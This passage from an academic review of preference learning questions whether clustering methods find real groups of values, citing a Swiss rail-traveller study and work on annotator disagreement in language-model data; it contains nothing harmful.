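Whether there are groups at all remains open. Carroll and colleagues also tried a mixed logit, which lets weights vary smoothly from person to person, but its log-likelihood was 76 lower than that of a model with the same weights for everybody. The simpler model is a mixed logit with no spread in its weights, so a properly fitted mixed logit should do at least as well. They call the result unreliable and set it aside, so the study has no usable comparison between groups and smooth variation.

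### Rail travellers and their values

In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) adapt the clustering method of Chakraborty and colleagues to find the "value systems" of a society. They apply it to 388 Swiss rail travellers, who each chose nine times between two routes. The model assumes three values (time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort), and each group has positive weights on these values that add up to 1.

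The researchers report three groups of travellers, with about 262 who mainly wanted comfort, 88 who wanted to save time and 38 who wanted to save money. The number of groups depended heavily on the researchers, who tried limits from two to twelve and found that the method always used as many groups as they allowed. Their measure of the balance between fit and separation was best with two groups, but two groups matched only 81.5% of the travellers' choices, hardly more than the 80.7% for one. They preferred three, which matched 84.5%.

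The groups differ in why people were travelling. Business trips made up 23% of the time-saving group and 9% of the whole sample, while shopping trips made up 16% of the money-saving group and 8% of the sample. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues rightly take this as a sign that the groups make sense, but we would also expect it if the same people saved time on business trips and money on shopping trips. Each traveller reported only one purpose, so the data can't show whether the groups reflect differences between people or between trips. The money-saving group also had a lower average income, and someone with less money may choose a cheaper ticket without caring any less about comfort.

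Another of their results suggests that the form of the reward matters more than the number of groups. In the main model, the learned scores for time, cost and comfort had to agree with fixed definitions of those values. When they relaxed this requirement, a model with a single group matched 89.5% of choices. A neural network that used one reward for everybody and did not refer to the three values matched about 96%. They conclude that people's preferences are more complex than a weighted sum of simple values.

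That high figure leaves open the possibility that one nonlinear reward explains much of what the three groups explain, but it doesn't prove that the travellers agree. They faced different pairs of routes, so a flexible network could memorise their answers, and the paper reports no test on choices that the network had not seen. Noise is another gap in the analysis, because every group's weights add up to 1, so no group can care less about everything, and the model has no separate measure of how consistently each person chose.

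### Separating mistakes from disagreement

Neither study asked people why they chose as they did. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) shows how asking can help. Annotators labelled how one English sentence related to another, for instance whether the first implied the second, and explained each label. In a second round, they judged whether each label and its explanation were valid. This separates labels based on a misreading from differing labels that each have a good reason. GPT-4 was the best automatic method for finding the errors but did worse than people.

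*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a review of such disagreement, cites evidence from two data sets used to train language models, in which people disagreed about more than 30% of the examples. Fewer than a quarter of those cases appeared to be pure mistakes, which is good evidence that researchers shouldn't treat all disagreement as noise. But the rest don't necessarily reflect different values, because an ambiguous prompt can lead two people with the same values to choose different answers.

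*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) goes further by separating the influence of the item from that of the annotator. In its case study, also about how sentences relate, much of the disagreement came from stable tendencies of particular annotators. This is evidence that people differ in lasting ways, but they may differ in how they read a sentence rather than in what they want. To apply the approach to rewards, researchers would need repeated choices from each person and the reasons for those choices.

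### Groups as summaries

A researcher can reply that groups don't have to be real to be useful. The smooth population supports this, since its three types came within 0.011 nats per person of the true model although no such groups existed. Three short descriptions are also easier to discuss than a curve, and a company designing three versions of a product may need such descriptions. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues defend their method partly as a balance between accuracy and an explanation that people can understand.

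This defence is sound if the groups predict choices not used to fit them, and if people keep choosing under similar conditions. The types that came from two distances to a goal would have passed such a test until the researcher swapped the distances. The defence also doesn't extend to rules that give each group its own claim, because dividing a smooth population into five groups instead of three doesn't reveal two more parties whose interests deserve protection.

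Researchers can often avoid grouping altogether. *ValuePilot* (2025) collected ratings of six values from forty people and found wide variation with no dominant pattern, which supports the claim that people's values differ without assuming that people fall into groups. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) estimates separate preferences for each of 2,387 annotators from their choices between language model outputs. It estimates fifteen feature weights per annotator and includes people who gave as few as twenty responses, so some of the individual estimates must be very uncertain. Individual estimates can also contain the same errors about attention and context as types do, but a decision rule can use them directly, without anyone having to settle how many types of people there are.
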